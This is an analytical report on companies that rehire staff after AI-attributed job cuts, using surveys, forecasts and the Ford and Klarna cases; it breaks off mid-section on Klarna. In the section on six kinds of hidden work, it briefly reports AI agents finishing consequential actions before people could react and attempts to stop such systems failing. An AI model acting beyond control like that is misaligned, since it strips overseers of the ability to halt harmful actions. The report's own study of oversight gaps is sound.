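# What reversed AI job cuts reveal about hidden human oversight

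## How cutting a job can expose oversight that nobody had recorded

Companies around the world have been cutting jobs and naming artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason. Some have later hired people to do the same or similar work again. By October 2026 this pattern had a nickname, the "AI boomerang", but *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026) noted that it is hard to know how often it happens. In this report, a reversal means that a company restores a role, or cancels its removal, after saying that AI would make the role unnecessary.

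One explanation for reversals is that the people who left had been doing more than anyone knew. Hidden oversight is the checking, correcting and stopping that people do but that isn't in their job description or any other record. If a job includes a lot of it, a company can automate every documented task and still lose something it needs. Anyone deciding whether an AI system can run without the people around it needs to know how likely that loss is.

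In this invented example, Dana answers the telephone for a broadband company. In one day she takes 60 calls, mostly about forgotten passwords and confusing bills. Four callers complain that their service is about to stop a week early. Dana finds that all four filled in the same online form, which asks for an "end date" without explaining that this is the day the service stops. She corrects the four dates and writes to the website's manager, who changes the wording. While looking up another caller's bill, she sees that a colleague has entered a refund of £480 instead of £48, and she corrects it before the payment goes out. Later, a man passes every security question, then asks to change the email address on an account and immediately afterwards the bank details. Something about the order of the requests bothers her, so she refuses the change and passes the call to the fraud team.

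Her employer counts calls, their length, and whether the worker settled them without a transfer.

| What Dana did | What appears in the call statistics |
|---|---|
| Answered 54 ordinary questions | 54 calls, settled, normal length |
| Noticed that the form was misleading customers and got it changed | 4 calls, settled, rather long; fewer calls in later weeks |
| Corrected a colleague's refund | 1 billing call, very long |
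| Recognised a likely fraud | 1 call, not settled, transferred |

The company's records show all of Dana's ordinary answers. Her other acts appear only as slow calls and a transfer, which count against her, and the repaired form appears as falling demand, which is an argument for employing fewer people. Suppose the company now buys an AI system that answers customers' questions as well as Dana does, and lets her go. A current model could easily compare a refund with a bill, but this one doesn't because nobody knew Dana looked at the refund records, so nobody connected the system to them.

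### Work as described and work as done

Real telephone operators closely resemble Dana. *Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers* (Muller, Carr and colleagues, 1995) reports a study of directory-assistance operators, who look up numbers for callers, at the American telephone company US West. The average call took less than half a minute, and companies in the business cared about tenths of a second. The researchers filmed ten operators for an hour each, had them watch the tapes and explain what they were doing, and analysed fifty calls from each. In 53 percent of the calls, the operator did some kind of "knowledge work", such as working out what a confused caller needed. One caller asked for "Vialsystics" and meant vital statistics, the office that keeps birth records. At a second office 700 miles away, where an observer scored 410 calls live, the figure was 41 percent.

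Earlier researchers had modelled the work of toll operators, who help to place and bill calls, as routine and typically free of problem solving. Muller and colleagues sat with one toll operator for 128 calls and counted knowledge work in 38 percent of them, including diagnosing other operators' errors and database faults. The share was 17 percent in calls that were only about placing and billing, and the earlier models had probably covered only those calls.

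These numbers count knowledge work, which is a wider category than hidden oversight, and much of it was simply good service. The result about diagnosing errors came from one operator, and the researchers called it tentative. The operators' union also chose the ten people who were filmed, at a time when the union and the company were together rewriting other job descriptions to recognise knowledge work. Still, the observers found a great deal of judgment in a job that looked like typing names into a computer.

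Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, which is how people assume work should go, from work-as-done, which is what happens (Hollnagel, 2017, *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*). The part of the imagined work that somebody has written down can be called "work as described". Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, drew on close observation of workplaces to argue that manuals, training programmes and job descriptions usually differ fundamentally from how people work, and that organisations rely on them anyway.

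Carelessness only partly explains the gap between planned and actual work. Hollnagel points out that a person planning her own day soon notices when the plan was wrong and adjusts it. A person planning other people's work, from another building and months ahead, gets little of that feedback, and what arrives is late and incomplete. Conditions also vary too much for any written procedure to cover them all. Hollnagel treats the gap as a source of information about what the job demands, not as a fault in itself, and it may be harmless. Numbers also leave out parts of the work. Star and Strauss (1999) write in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that people always see work "through a selection of indicators", and a call count is one such indicator.

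The gap starts to cost money when somebody reorganises the work. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, observed that planners allot no time or staff to work they do not know about, so restructuring often eliminates it. Her example is Apple's corporate library, which the company closed to save money. An executive who toured it in 1997 said the engineers should already know all this. Nardi does not report what Apple lost by closing the library, so the example illustrates how managers overlook such work better than it illustrates the harm of cutting it.

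Her account of what happened next at US West is stronger evidence. The company had designed a partly automated directory service around a standard call. The design was poor and left out the variety of real calls. Muller's team then redesigned the service using what they had learned about the operators' work. The new version did better with both customers and operators, and took less time per inquiry. Knowing how the work was actually done improved the automation in this case, so such knowledge need not be an argument against automating.

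### Knowledge that people cannot fully state

Some work stays hidden because the worker could not describe it if asked. It relies on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person uses but has not written down and may be unable to state in full. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. For example, most people recognise a friend's face at once but cannot explain how.

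The definition covers some oversight that is easy to explain and some that is hard to explain. Dana could have explained the problem with the form in a minute if anyone had asked. Her suspicion of the caller is harder to explain. She might say that "the order was odd", but a colleague who applied that as a rule would stop many honest customers.

Tacit knowledge long looked like a barrier to automation, because a programmer cannot write down a rule that nobody can state. Systems that learn from examples have weakened that barrier. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes a company that gave more than 5,000 customer-support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The assistant had spread conversational know-how that the skilled workers may never have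 put into words. It could learn this know-how because the company had kept the conversations that contained it. But Dana's glance at a colleague's refund took place outside any conversation, so a system trained on her calls could not have learned it.

### Why a caught error leaves no trace

If an error in a refund gets through, somebody complains and the company may investigate, but if somebody catches it first, the customer just receives the usual amount. Hollnagel points out that organisations must often explain work that went wrong but almost never examine work that went right. For example, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes hospital staff who work around obstacles such as missing equipment and complete the patient's care without necessarily reporting the obstacle.

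A little arithmetic shows how much this can conceal. The catch rate is the share of errors that a checker finds and corrects before they do harm. An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches the customer, the product or the plant. Then

escaped errors = errors made × (1 − catch rate).

In a hypothetical example, one office makes 100 errors a month and catches 95 of them, while another makes 5 and catches none. Both let 5 errors through, so a manager who sees only complaints cannot tell the offices apart. If both offices then cut anyone who checks the work, the first will let through 100 errors a month and the second will still let through 5.

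Managers reward work they can see. An engineer at a car company told Repenning and Sterman (2001), "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened." Their paper of the same name draws on more than a dozen case studies of firms trying to improve how they worked. It also describes a "grace period" after supervisors put off maintenance, when output rises because the machines keep running, before the breakdowns begin.

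Repenning and Sterman give a worked example of how managers can misjudge a gain in output. Managers press for six more hours of production per worker each week. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and four by quietly dropping maintenance, training and improvement. The managers see six hours gained and credit the extra effort with three times what it produced. The example concerns maintenance and process improvement, so applying it to error-catching is an analogy, though a close one, because in both cases skipping the work saves time immediately and the harm appears later. Repenning and Sterman also found that engineers routinely hid serious design problems for fear of punishment. Someone who fixes a colleague's mistake may keep quiet for a kinder reason, but the problem still goes unrecorded.

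### Six kinds of hidden work

The word "judgment" is too vague to use when deciding whether a machine has taken over a job. The acts described so far fall into six kinds, and an act can belong to more than one.

1. Noticing that a case is unusual. Dana's fraudulent caller gave correct answers to every question on the list. Somebody had to see that the ordinary procedure did not fit before any other procedure could start.

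2. Supplying missing context, meaning information that the request or the file lacks. The toll operator at US West knew of a forest fire in Montana and helped a customer find another way to reach someone on the far side of it. In software, *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) relays developers' reports that an AI model missed the need to keep new code working with older versions, which people on the project simply knew.

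3. Catching others' errors. The "other" may be a colleague, a customer or an AI system. Among the incidents collected in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) is one in which a firm published work made with AI tools and an academic outside the firm found the errors afterwards.

4. Repairing the damage. Someone has to correct the account and calm the customer, and often redo the work. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) would count rework, recovery and the handling of exceptions against the gains from AI, along with the human review. A company that leaves them out will overstate what it saved.

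5. Deciding to stop or escalate. Escalation is handing a case to someone with more knowledge or authority. The decision is worth little without the means to carry it out: *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* includes cases where an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, finished a consequential action before anyone could react, and others where a person saw the problem and the attempt to stop the system failed.

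6. Passing knowledge on. Dana's note to the website's keeper belongs here, and so does whatever she tells a new colleague over lunch. People can also hold such knowledge back. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* warns that workers who expect a company to use their contributions against them begin to withhold what they know.

Supplying context and passing knowledge on are often plain helpfulness. They become oversight when an error would get through without them.

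### Monitoring, deskilling and scalable oversight

Monitoring means watching an automated system to notice when it goes wrong and step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how people may divide this work, with an operator following individual outputs, a specialist reviewing borderline cases, and developers studying the system's behaviour over time. Companies often give monitoring to the people who remain after a job cut, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people find it hard.

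Deskilling is the loss of an ability, in a person or a workforce, because a machine now does the work that built and maintained it. The lost ability may be the habit of checking. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts a large collection of scenarios about AI agents at work, and in 17 percent of them the worker stops questioning or independently judging what the agent produces. These scenarios are imagined risks, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens.

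Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people reliably judge AI work that is too extensive or too difficult for them to check unaided. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says these methods are needed when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

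### The claim and its main rival

When a company reverses an AI job cut, the reversal may show what the AI was not doing. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* makes a similar claim, that organisations often learn what human judgment was worth after making it scarce. Bussewitz quotes Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying that companies miss the invisible work employees do beyond their job descriptions. Hiring managers also told the staffing firm Robert Half that they had refilled jobs cut because of AI because the roles needed human oversight, or skills such as quality control.

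A reversed job cut reveals hidden oversight only if the people who left did unrecorded checking, the AI did not do it, errors escaped as a result, and the company restored the role for that reason. General talk of invisible work does not establish this. Summers's examples are sensing moods, impromptu meetings and trust within a team, and a company could lose all of those without more errors reaching customers.

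The main rival explanation is that a reversal may show only bad forecasting, rising demand or a change of strategy. A company may have overestimated how well the AI would do the recorded part of the job, or it may have more customers than before. Bussewitz also reports that some of this year's cuts were made to free money for AI, and a role cut for that reason can return when there is money for it again. Some of the evidence fits either explanation. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, quotes the view that firms decide on "an incomplete picture of what their employees can do with or without AI". The firms could be unaware of work like Dana's refund check, or they could lack an accurate estimate of how well the software answers the phone.

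If the broadband company rehired Dana in the spring, the job advertisement wouldn't show whether it had discovered a run of tenfold refunds or had bought a competitor and was getting twice as many calls.

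## Judging whether a rehiring shows that the automation failed

Several firms have surveyed employers about AI job cuts and reversals, and one has surveyed workers. All of them sell services to companies that are reorganising their staff, but their surveys are still the best evidence on how common reversals are. People who repeat the results often apply a percentage to the wrong group, which can make reversals look several times more common than they are.

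### Whom each percentage describes

The most quoted figure comes from *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. In February and March 2025, a research firm surveyed 1,163 senior leaders of medium and large organisations for Orgvue. Of these leaders, 39 percent said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55 percent of that group admitted wrong decisions about the redundancies. So about 21 percent of all the leaders surveyed (0.39 × 0.55) admitted wrong decisions, not the 55 percent of businesses in the title.

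A wrong decision about redundancies doesn't necessarily mean the automation failed. A leader may have dismissed too many people, or the wrong ones, even though the software worked as intended. Orgvue's release gives no count of jobs that came back, but HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* summarised the result as 55 percent calling the cuts the wrong decision. The answers also concern AI systems from early 2025 and before, and today's are much more capable.

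Robert Half, which earns money when companies hire, asked about restored jobs directly. For the United States, its *Navigating the AI era* reports that 32 percent of those "who eliminated positions after implementing AI" later restored them. One of the firm's executives used the same base on the television station WPXI, and the software vendor Rework quotes 29 percent, also as a share of companies that had laid people off. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*, which draws on a survey of more than 2,000 hiring managers, is worded as if three in ten of all employers had cut jobs after adopting AI and then restored them, but the other sources show that the right base is those who made cuts. If one employer in five had cut jobs because of AI, 32 percent of them would be about 6 percent of all employers.

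Careerminds, which sells skills-mapping software and outplacement (help for dismissed workers in finding new jobs), found a much higher figure. Its survey, *AI-led layoffs* (2026), questioned 600 human-resources professionals in February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the past year. Of the companies with AI-led layoffs, 33 percent had already rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles they cut, and another 36 percent had rehired for more than half. The combined share, more than two-thirds, is about twice Robert Half's. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since a hiring manager may know only one team and a human-resources department sees the whole company. Whatever the cause, the gap is too wide to treat either number as the rate at which AI job cuts fail.

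*AI Rebounding*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), reports that SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees and job candidates, had a research firm survey 2,036 employed adults online in June and July 2026, about half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Nineteen percent of the Americans and 13 percent of the British said they had lost a job to AI and then been asked back by the same employer. The headline of Hong's article described the American figure as nearly 20 percent of the American workers whom AI had replaced, but the 19 percent is a share of all the Americans surveyed, including those who never lost a job.

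SHL's result is implausible if read literally. Fortune (2026), reporting on a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, puts the number of American jobs at about 125 million, and 19 percent of that would be some 24 million people. Hong reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 176,000 announced job cuts for which employers cited AI from January 2025 to October 2026. Challenger surely misses many cuts because it counts only announced ones, but it would have to miss more than 99 percent of them for SHL's figure to be right. Some respondents probably understood the question more broadly than SHL intended. SmarterArticles adds that the question was about being invited back, which doesn't mean that the person was rehired.

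### The reasons employers give

Robert Half also asked why the jobs came back, and its Canadian survey has the fullest answers. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports that the firm surveyed 1,365 hiring managers. Of those whose organisations had cut jobs after adopting AI, 34 percent had since restored the same or very similar jobs, and they gave eight reasons. The right-hand column below interprets those reasons and is not part of the survey.

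| Reason for restoring the role | Share naming it | Does it point to hidden oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| AI needed more human oversight and quality control than expected | 38% | Perhaps; the checking may be old work or new work |
| Business demand rose | 38% | No |
| The role involved managing relationships | 37% | Only if those relationships helped to catch errors |
| Teams did not adopt the AI tools fully or consistently | 37% | No; the AI had not taken over the work |
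| The role needed institutional knowledge or context | 36% | Yes, if errors got through without it |
| Productivity gains were smaller than expected | 35% | No; this is a bad forecast |
| Risk or compliance concerns emerged without a person in the role | 35% | Perhaps |
| Remaining staff were burnt out or overloaded | 33% | Perhaps; they may have inherited unrecorded work, or simply more work |

Out of every 100 Canadian employers that cut jobs, 66 had not restored them when Robert Half asked. Of the 34 that had, about 13 named an unexpected need for oversight and quality control (0.34 × 0.38 is about 0.13), and about 13 named rising demand. These groups overlap heavily, since the eight percentages add up to 289 and the average manager therefore named nearly three reasons. The order of the list means little because the sample is small. Even if all 1,365 managers had cut jobs, only about 464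 would have restored any, and with a sample of that size each percentage could easily be off by four points.

American managers gave similar answers. They most often cited institutional knowledge or context (40 percent), followed by relationship management and higher demand (39 percent each) and oversight and quality control (38 percent). Those citing oversight and quality control represent about 12 in every 100 American employers that cut jobs.

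Even the 13 percent probably overstates the case for hidden oversight, because Robert Half's wording, "more oversight than expected," covers two situations that call for different remedies. In one, a worker like Dana had been checking refunds all along, and nobody noticed until she left. In the other, the AI makes mistakes of its own, and the company needs someone to read its output, which is a new job. This new kind of checking is common. Canadian workers told Robert Half that checking and refining take up a third of their time on tasks they do with generative AI.

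One result from Careerminds comes closer to separating hidden oversight from the main rival explanation, bad forecasting. Asked what would have improved the restructuring, 54 percent of respondents chose a clearer understanding of what AI can do, while 41 percent chose more data on employees' capabilities and skills. If ignorance of people's work were the main problem, the second answer would probably have led. This is only a hint, because respondents could evidently choose both answers and may not have known what they were missing. A third of respondents also reported losing critical skills and expertise, but the skills a company knows it has lost include many that were in the job description.

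### Forecasts from Gartner and Forrester

Articles about reversals tend to mix these surveys with predictions from Forrester and from Gartner, which also sells research and advice to managers. Gartner alone has made three predictions, each about a different quantity.

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to shrink their customer-service staff significantly would abandon those plans. Its poll of 163 service leaders found that 95 percent planned to keep some human agents, which could mean very few. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. That September, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30 percent of employees laid off because AI replaced them.

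Figures for plans, companies and employees are easy to confuse. Tom's Guide's *Half of AI job cuts will be reversed by 2027* refers to job cuts in its headline, but the article reports Gartner's forecast for companies. If ten companies each lay off 100 people and five of them later rehire 60 each, half of the companies have reversed course and 30 percent of the people are back, so both of Gartner's 2026 forecasts would be right. If the five rehire only two people each, half of the companies have still reversed course, but 99 percent of the jobs cut are still gone.

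Careerminds reports that Forrester predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs by 2027. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) also credits Forrester with finding that 55 percent of employers regret such layoffs. Orgvue gives the same percentage, and Forrester may have been repeating it, so counting the two as separate measurements would be rash.

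None of these predictions has reached its target date. They are analysts' expectations, so they are not evidence that the automation failed in any particular case.

### Employers that had no trouble, or made no cuts

In the Careerminds survey, 21 percent of respondents said that AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems. Another 66 percent said that it had successfully replaced only some of the roles, and 12 percent said that the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) takes its headline from another question in the same survey, on which only 8 percent said they would repeat the restructuring unchanged. But half of respondents wanted no more than selective changes, such as choosing different roles to cut. If the same people answered both questions, more than half of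 those who had no operational problems would still do something differently. They may have been thinking of how they treated their staff, since 55 percent of companies had never formally discussed retraining or redeploying the people they dismissed.

Many employers have made no AI-related job cuts to reverse. Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20 percent had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Most of the others kept their headcount steady while serving more customers. In these cases AI saves labour by making new hires unnecessary, so there is no reversal to report.

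Business-wide estimates vary with the question. Allwork.Space's *1 in 3 Companies Have Already Cut Jobs Thanks to AI* (2026) reports a *Chief Executive* magazine survey in which nearly a third of American companies had reduced headcount because of AI, while 53 percent planned to expand their staff during 2026. In the working paper that Fortune covered, 44 percent of 750 American finance chiefs planned some AI-related cuts, but the cuts came to about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4 percent of the total. Worldwide, S&P Global found that the share of private firms reporting job losses from AI over the past year exceeded the share reporting gains by five percentage points. Many companies can make cuts while only a small share of jobs disappears, which is another reason not to treat a percentage of companies as a percentage of jobs.

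### What a reversal costs

Careerminds asked whether bringing roles back had cost more than cutting them had saved. It had for 31 percent of organisations, while 42 percent broke even and 27 percent saved money overall. In its heading for these results, Careerminds claims that 75 percent spent more than they saved, but that is true only if breaking even counts as a loss. Careerminds doesn't say how many people answered the question. It can't have been all 600, because the exact figure for breaking even is 42.37 percent, which no whole number of people out of 600 would give. The question probably went to organisations that had rehired. If so, about a quarter of the companies that reversed a cut still saved money by making it.

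Other evidence on cost is weaker. Gartner expects rehiring to cost significantly more because companies will compete for scarce workers and pay again for recruitment and training. In SHL's survey, 51 percent of workers whose employers had asked them back wanted a substantial pay rise, 42 percent wanted job security guarantees and 40 percent wanted to know how the company would use AI in their role. Those are opening demands, and they come from the same group whose size looked implausible.

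All of these figures leave out the errors that reached customers while the job was vacant. Suppose Dana earned £30,000 a year and her employer restored her job after six months. It would save £15,000 in wages, spend £11,000 on redundancy pay, recruitment and training, and report a gain of £4,000. Ten refunds like the one she corrected, each overpaid by £432, would turn that gain into a loss. But the overpayments would appear in the refunds budget, so a human-resources manager answering a survey would probably never see them.

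### Other reasons a job can disappear and come back

AI may have been only the stated reason for the cut. In Challenger's count, which Tilo (2026) reports in *AI rebounding will cost more*, employers cited AI for about 21 percent of American job cuts this year. Kathy Ross, an analyst at Gartner, said in February that broader economic conditions, and not automation alone, had influenced most of the recent workforce reductions. Executives have reasons to emphasize automation. SmarterArticles cites another Gartner analyst, Tori Paulman, as saying that more than half of the firm's large clients had received a savings target to meet through AI. A manager with such a target has to find jobs to cut and credit the AI, whether or not it is ready. Lucy Beaumont of SHL suggested to Bussewitz that shareholders may also welcome the cut.

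If an employer used AI as a pretext for job cuts, a later rehiring shows nothing about how well the AI worked. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because none of the sponsors says it asked employers whether AI was the true reason, and an employer who had used it as an excuse would have little to gain by admitting it.

Companies also rehire after layoffs that have nothing to do with AI. HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire* cites data from Visier, a workforce analytics firm, showing that employers were rehiring 5.3 percent of the employees they had dismissed. Among companies that added staff in 2025, 71 percent told *Chief Executive* that growing revenue was the key factor. Some jobs that companies said they cut because of AI would therefore have come back anyway. Estimating how many would require a comparison with jobs that similar companies cut for other reasons, which none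 of the surveys includes. Visier's figure can't be used for this comparison because it counts individual people who return, while Careerminds and Robert Half count roles that anyone may fill.

The restored job can differ from the old one. Forrester, in Stan's account, expects the work to come back offshore or at significantly lower wages. This seems to conflict with Gartner's forecast of higher costs, but both may happen in different occupations. A company that pays more to get an experienced worker back probably missed something that only experience supplies. A company that hires beginners abroad has shown that it needs people, but it hasn't recovered what the departed workers knew. Either it can do without that knowledge or it still doesn't know what it lost. Gartner also expects companies to use different job titles, so anyone searching for the old title will miss the reversal.

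The cases that reach the press are a biased sample. Ford, Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and IBM are well known because the public heard about both the automation and the return to people. When a company's AI works, reporters have no reversal to write about. Some failures are missing too, because companies don't always publicise their U-turns, as Beaumont told Bussewitz. The most worrying omission is the company that lost its error-catching and never noticed. More errors now escape, but because the company hasn't reversed its cut, it would be among the 66 in 100 Canadian employers in Robert Half's survey that restored nothing, even though the cut may have been a mistake.

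### Five questions to ask about a case

A reversal is therefore a reason to investigate whether the automation failed, but it doesn't establish that it did. Anyone with access to the company, or to good reporting about it, can learn more by asking five questions.

1. Did the company really remove the role? Payroll records from before and after the cut will show this, provided they include contractors. If the company cancelled the cut before anyone left, the work never went undone, and the case can show only that somebody changed their mind.

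2. Did the AI really take over the work? Ask when the system went into use and what share of cases it completed without help. If colleagues absorbed the work, or half of the teams ignored the software, the case is no test of the AI.

3. What failed? Complaints and corrections should show which errors escaped, and when they began. Find out whether the departed workers used to catch such errors unasked. Long queues suggest a shortage of staff, and mistakes that only the AI makes suggest a need for new checks.

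4. Who returned? The same people, or others with similar experience, would suggest that the company missed their knowledge. Cheaper beginners would suggest that it mainly missed their labour.

5. What do they do now? Compare the new job description with the old one. If the new one contains a check that the old one left out, the company has written down a piece of oversight that used to be hidden. It may instead have invented a check for the AI's own mistakes, so it is worth asking a former employee whether anyone did it before.

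Suppose Dana's employer let 15 people go in March, its AI system was answering most calls by April, and customers began receiving refunds ten times too large in May. Suppose the company then rehired three of the 15 in July and added a daily comparison of refunds with bills to their duties. That would be good evidence of hidden oversight. But if the records showed that the AI system only went into use in August, the rehiring would not show that the automation had failed, because it happened before the system was in use.

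## Four companies that restored roles, and the work that had been missing

The best-known cases, Ford, Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and IBM, differ more than the retellings suggest. Ford's case is the best evidence that experienced people catch faults that automated systems miss, but nobody has shown that Ford removed those people because of AI. Klarna resumed recruiting customer-service agents, though as freelancers. Commonwealth Bank cancelled its cuts before all the affected staff had left, and IBM probably never reversed its cuts.

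### Ford

In June 2026 Ford executives told reporters that the carmaker had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, after its automated quality systems had disappointed. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*, which carries Bloomberg's story, describes many of these "gray beards", as they are known inside the company, as former employees and others as coming from suppliers. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) also includes people whom Ford promoted, and Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) adds recruits from rival carmakers. Ford's own announcement (2026) puts the number of hires at roughly 300. None of these accounts gives the number who had worked for Ford before, so they don't support headlines that Ford "rehired" 350 engineers.

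Ford may not have laid these engineers off because of AI, though popular accounts say it did. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, says only that the engineers left, and The Next Web found him vague about why. FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* refers to "AI-related layoffs", and CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* reports that Ford let experienced engineers go before their knowledge could train the AI. Both articles rely on Poon's remarks.

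The big job cuts that reporters have traced had stated reasons other than AI. Carscoops blames the shortage of expertise on a 2019 restructuring, when Ford cut 7,000 jobs to flatten its management and become more agile. Ford cut more jobs in 2022, including those of some combustion-engine engineers. Fortune (2022) reported that chief executive Jim Farley wanted lower costs and a faster move to electric vehicles. Some veterans may have retired. So there is no good evidence that Ford dismissed any of the 350 because of AI, and the case doesn't clearly meet the definition of a reversal.

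Poon did admit to a mistake about AI. He said Ford had thought that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements" would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Design requirements are work as described. They might specify the force a latch must withstand, for instance, but an engineer who has worked on three generations of latches knows which shape sticks after a winter of road salt. On this account, Ford wrongly expected software to make up for the experience it was losing, for whatever reason.

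The coverage often confuses these design tools with a separate system that inspects vehicles on the assembly line. CBT News reports that 900 AI-assisted cameras missed defects that experienced staff caught. Ford kept the cameras and added more, reaching over 1,000 in 33 plants by June 2026, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The system uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections, and alerts the operator to faults so they can be corrected before the part moves down the line. The cameras didn't simply replace inspectors. *Ford Fixing MIA Quality Control, ASAP* (The Truth About Cars, 2024) describes how Ford also brought in hundreds of new quality inspectors when it installed the cameras at its Kentucky truck plant. The cameras check whether a connector has been fully pushed in, while the veterans look for design faults, such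 as a connector that lets in water, so the veterans' arrival doesn't show that the cameras were bad at their own job.

Ford had plenty of warning that something was wrong. According to Carscoops, the redesigned Super Duty truck of 2023 had hundreds of quality defects, which forced Ford to slow production and inspect finished trucks by hand, at a cost of $1 billion. By mid-2024 recalls were costing $4.8 billion a year, according to Rogelberg. *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year* (Wehner and Genovese, 2025) reports, from federal safety data, that Ford issued 152 recalls in 2025, an industry record. These are escaped errors, but a recall doesn't identify the missing check that would have caught the fault.

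Ford now describes the veterans as "internal auditors". They have no daily production schedule. Each week they run mandatory design reviews to look for possible points of failure before the drawings reach the factory. They also correct the AI tools, rebuild the tools' training data, and teach younger engineers. In one example reported by Carscoops, a specialist named Samuel Matt and his team were testing a new option for the Explorer when they found that part of the manual tailgate closure didn't work, early enough to fix it before launch.

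People at Ford are now catching others' errors, supplying context and passing knowledge on. We can only infer that the engineers who left had done the same things without anyone recording it, but Poon's remark that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers supports the inference. A full-time auditor with no production schedule probably has more time to look for faults than any of the departed engineers had, so some of the new catches may come from checks that nobody did before. In either case, Ford has now made the work part of someone's job. Its supply-chain chief, Liz Door, says in the announcement that it is easy to celebrate heroes who fix problems and that Ford would rather celebrate zero defects. This policy addresses nearly the same complaint that Repenning and Sterman heard from their engineer.

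### What Ford's quality figures can and cannot show

The figure behind most of the headlines comes from J.D. Power, a research firm that asks buyers about problems in the first 90 days of ownership. By Ford's count, Ford ranked 15th among mainstream brands in 2023, tenth in 2025 and first in 2026. The Next Web gives the 2026 score as 152 problems per 100 vehicles (the match with the 152 recalls is a coincidence). Ford says that is 41 fewer than the year before, a drop of about a fifth.

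Ford's recall record still looks terrible, but recalls so far are weak evidence about the veterans' work, good or bad. *Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths* (Kalmowitz, 2026) counts 249 recalls in two years, covering 28 million vehicles. If those two years are 2025 and 2026, about 97 of the recalls belong to 2026, roughly a third fewer than the year before. Ford's management explained on a 2025 earnings call, transcribed by Equibles, that recalls peak when a vehicle is three to five years old. A truck built in 2023 reaches that age between 2026 and 2028, so most of this year's recalls probably concern vehicles that no veteran reviewed at the design stage.

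Warranty costs are more encouraging. Ford says they fell in 2025 and expects them to fall again in 2026. In *Ford Earnings*, a Morningstar analyst note, Whiston (2026) judged in October that the company was doing well on the materials and warranty costs it could control.

It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the 350 engineers, because Ford made many other changes in the same three years. It replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, and put those departments, which had often worked in isolation, under one organisation. It also began checking suppliers' designs earlier, and credits this with a 30 percent fall in problems at launch. The biggest gain in the J.D. Power survey was in infotainment, the screens and software that drivers use for music and navigation. Veteran hardware engineers probably didn't cause that gain. More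 likely causes are the 40-person software-quality team that The Next Web describes and more than 100,000 new AI-powered tests.

Some of the improvement probably came from using more AI. A second version of the announcement, on Ford's website (Ford, 2026), adds AI vision systems to the list of causes. Engine tests produce hundreds of complicated traces a day, and Poon says AI is better than a human expert at noticing that one of them is slightly different. He was speaking to Ford's communications manager in *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (Ghacham, 2026). Ford also lengthened the tests, and at one plant workers now take engines apart every day and check the oil for small amounts of metal. Any of these checks could catch a fault that a design review missed.

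To measure how much the veterans contributed, Ford could compare models whose designs they reviewed from the start with models they joined late, or count the faults that only a veteran had spotted. Its announcements include neither the comparison nor the count. Executives are well placed to judge and say the veterans were "at the heart" of the turnaround, but they said this while celebrating an award.

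### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, went from 3,800 employees to 2,000 while it moved work to AI. Gizmodo reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, called this "natural attrition". The company had stopped hiring and was not replacing people who left. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* says instead that Klarna had let go of 40 percent of its staff. Neither account shows how many customer-service agents lost their work, because the headcount covers every department and excludes the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside contractors.

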